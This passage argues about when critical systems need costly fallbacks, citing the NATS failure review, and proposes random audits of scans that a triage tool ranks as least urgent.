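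The main difficulty with a fallback is its cost. The reviewers of the NATS failure decided that 200 standby staff weren't worth the money. I would require a fallback only where a few hours without the system could injure people or interrupt an essential service, and rely on staged release for everything else. Even then, a fallback helps only if someone knows to use it. If the triage tool puts urgent scans at the bottom of the list and nobody notices, radiologists will keep following its order, so hospitals would also need someone to regularly check a random sample of the scans it ranks as least urgent.
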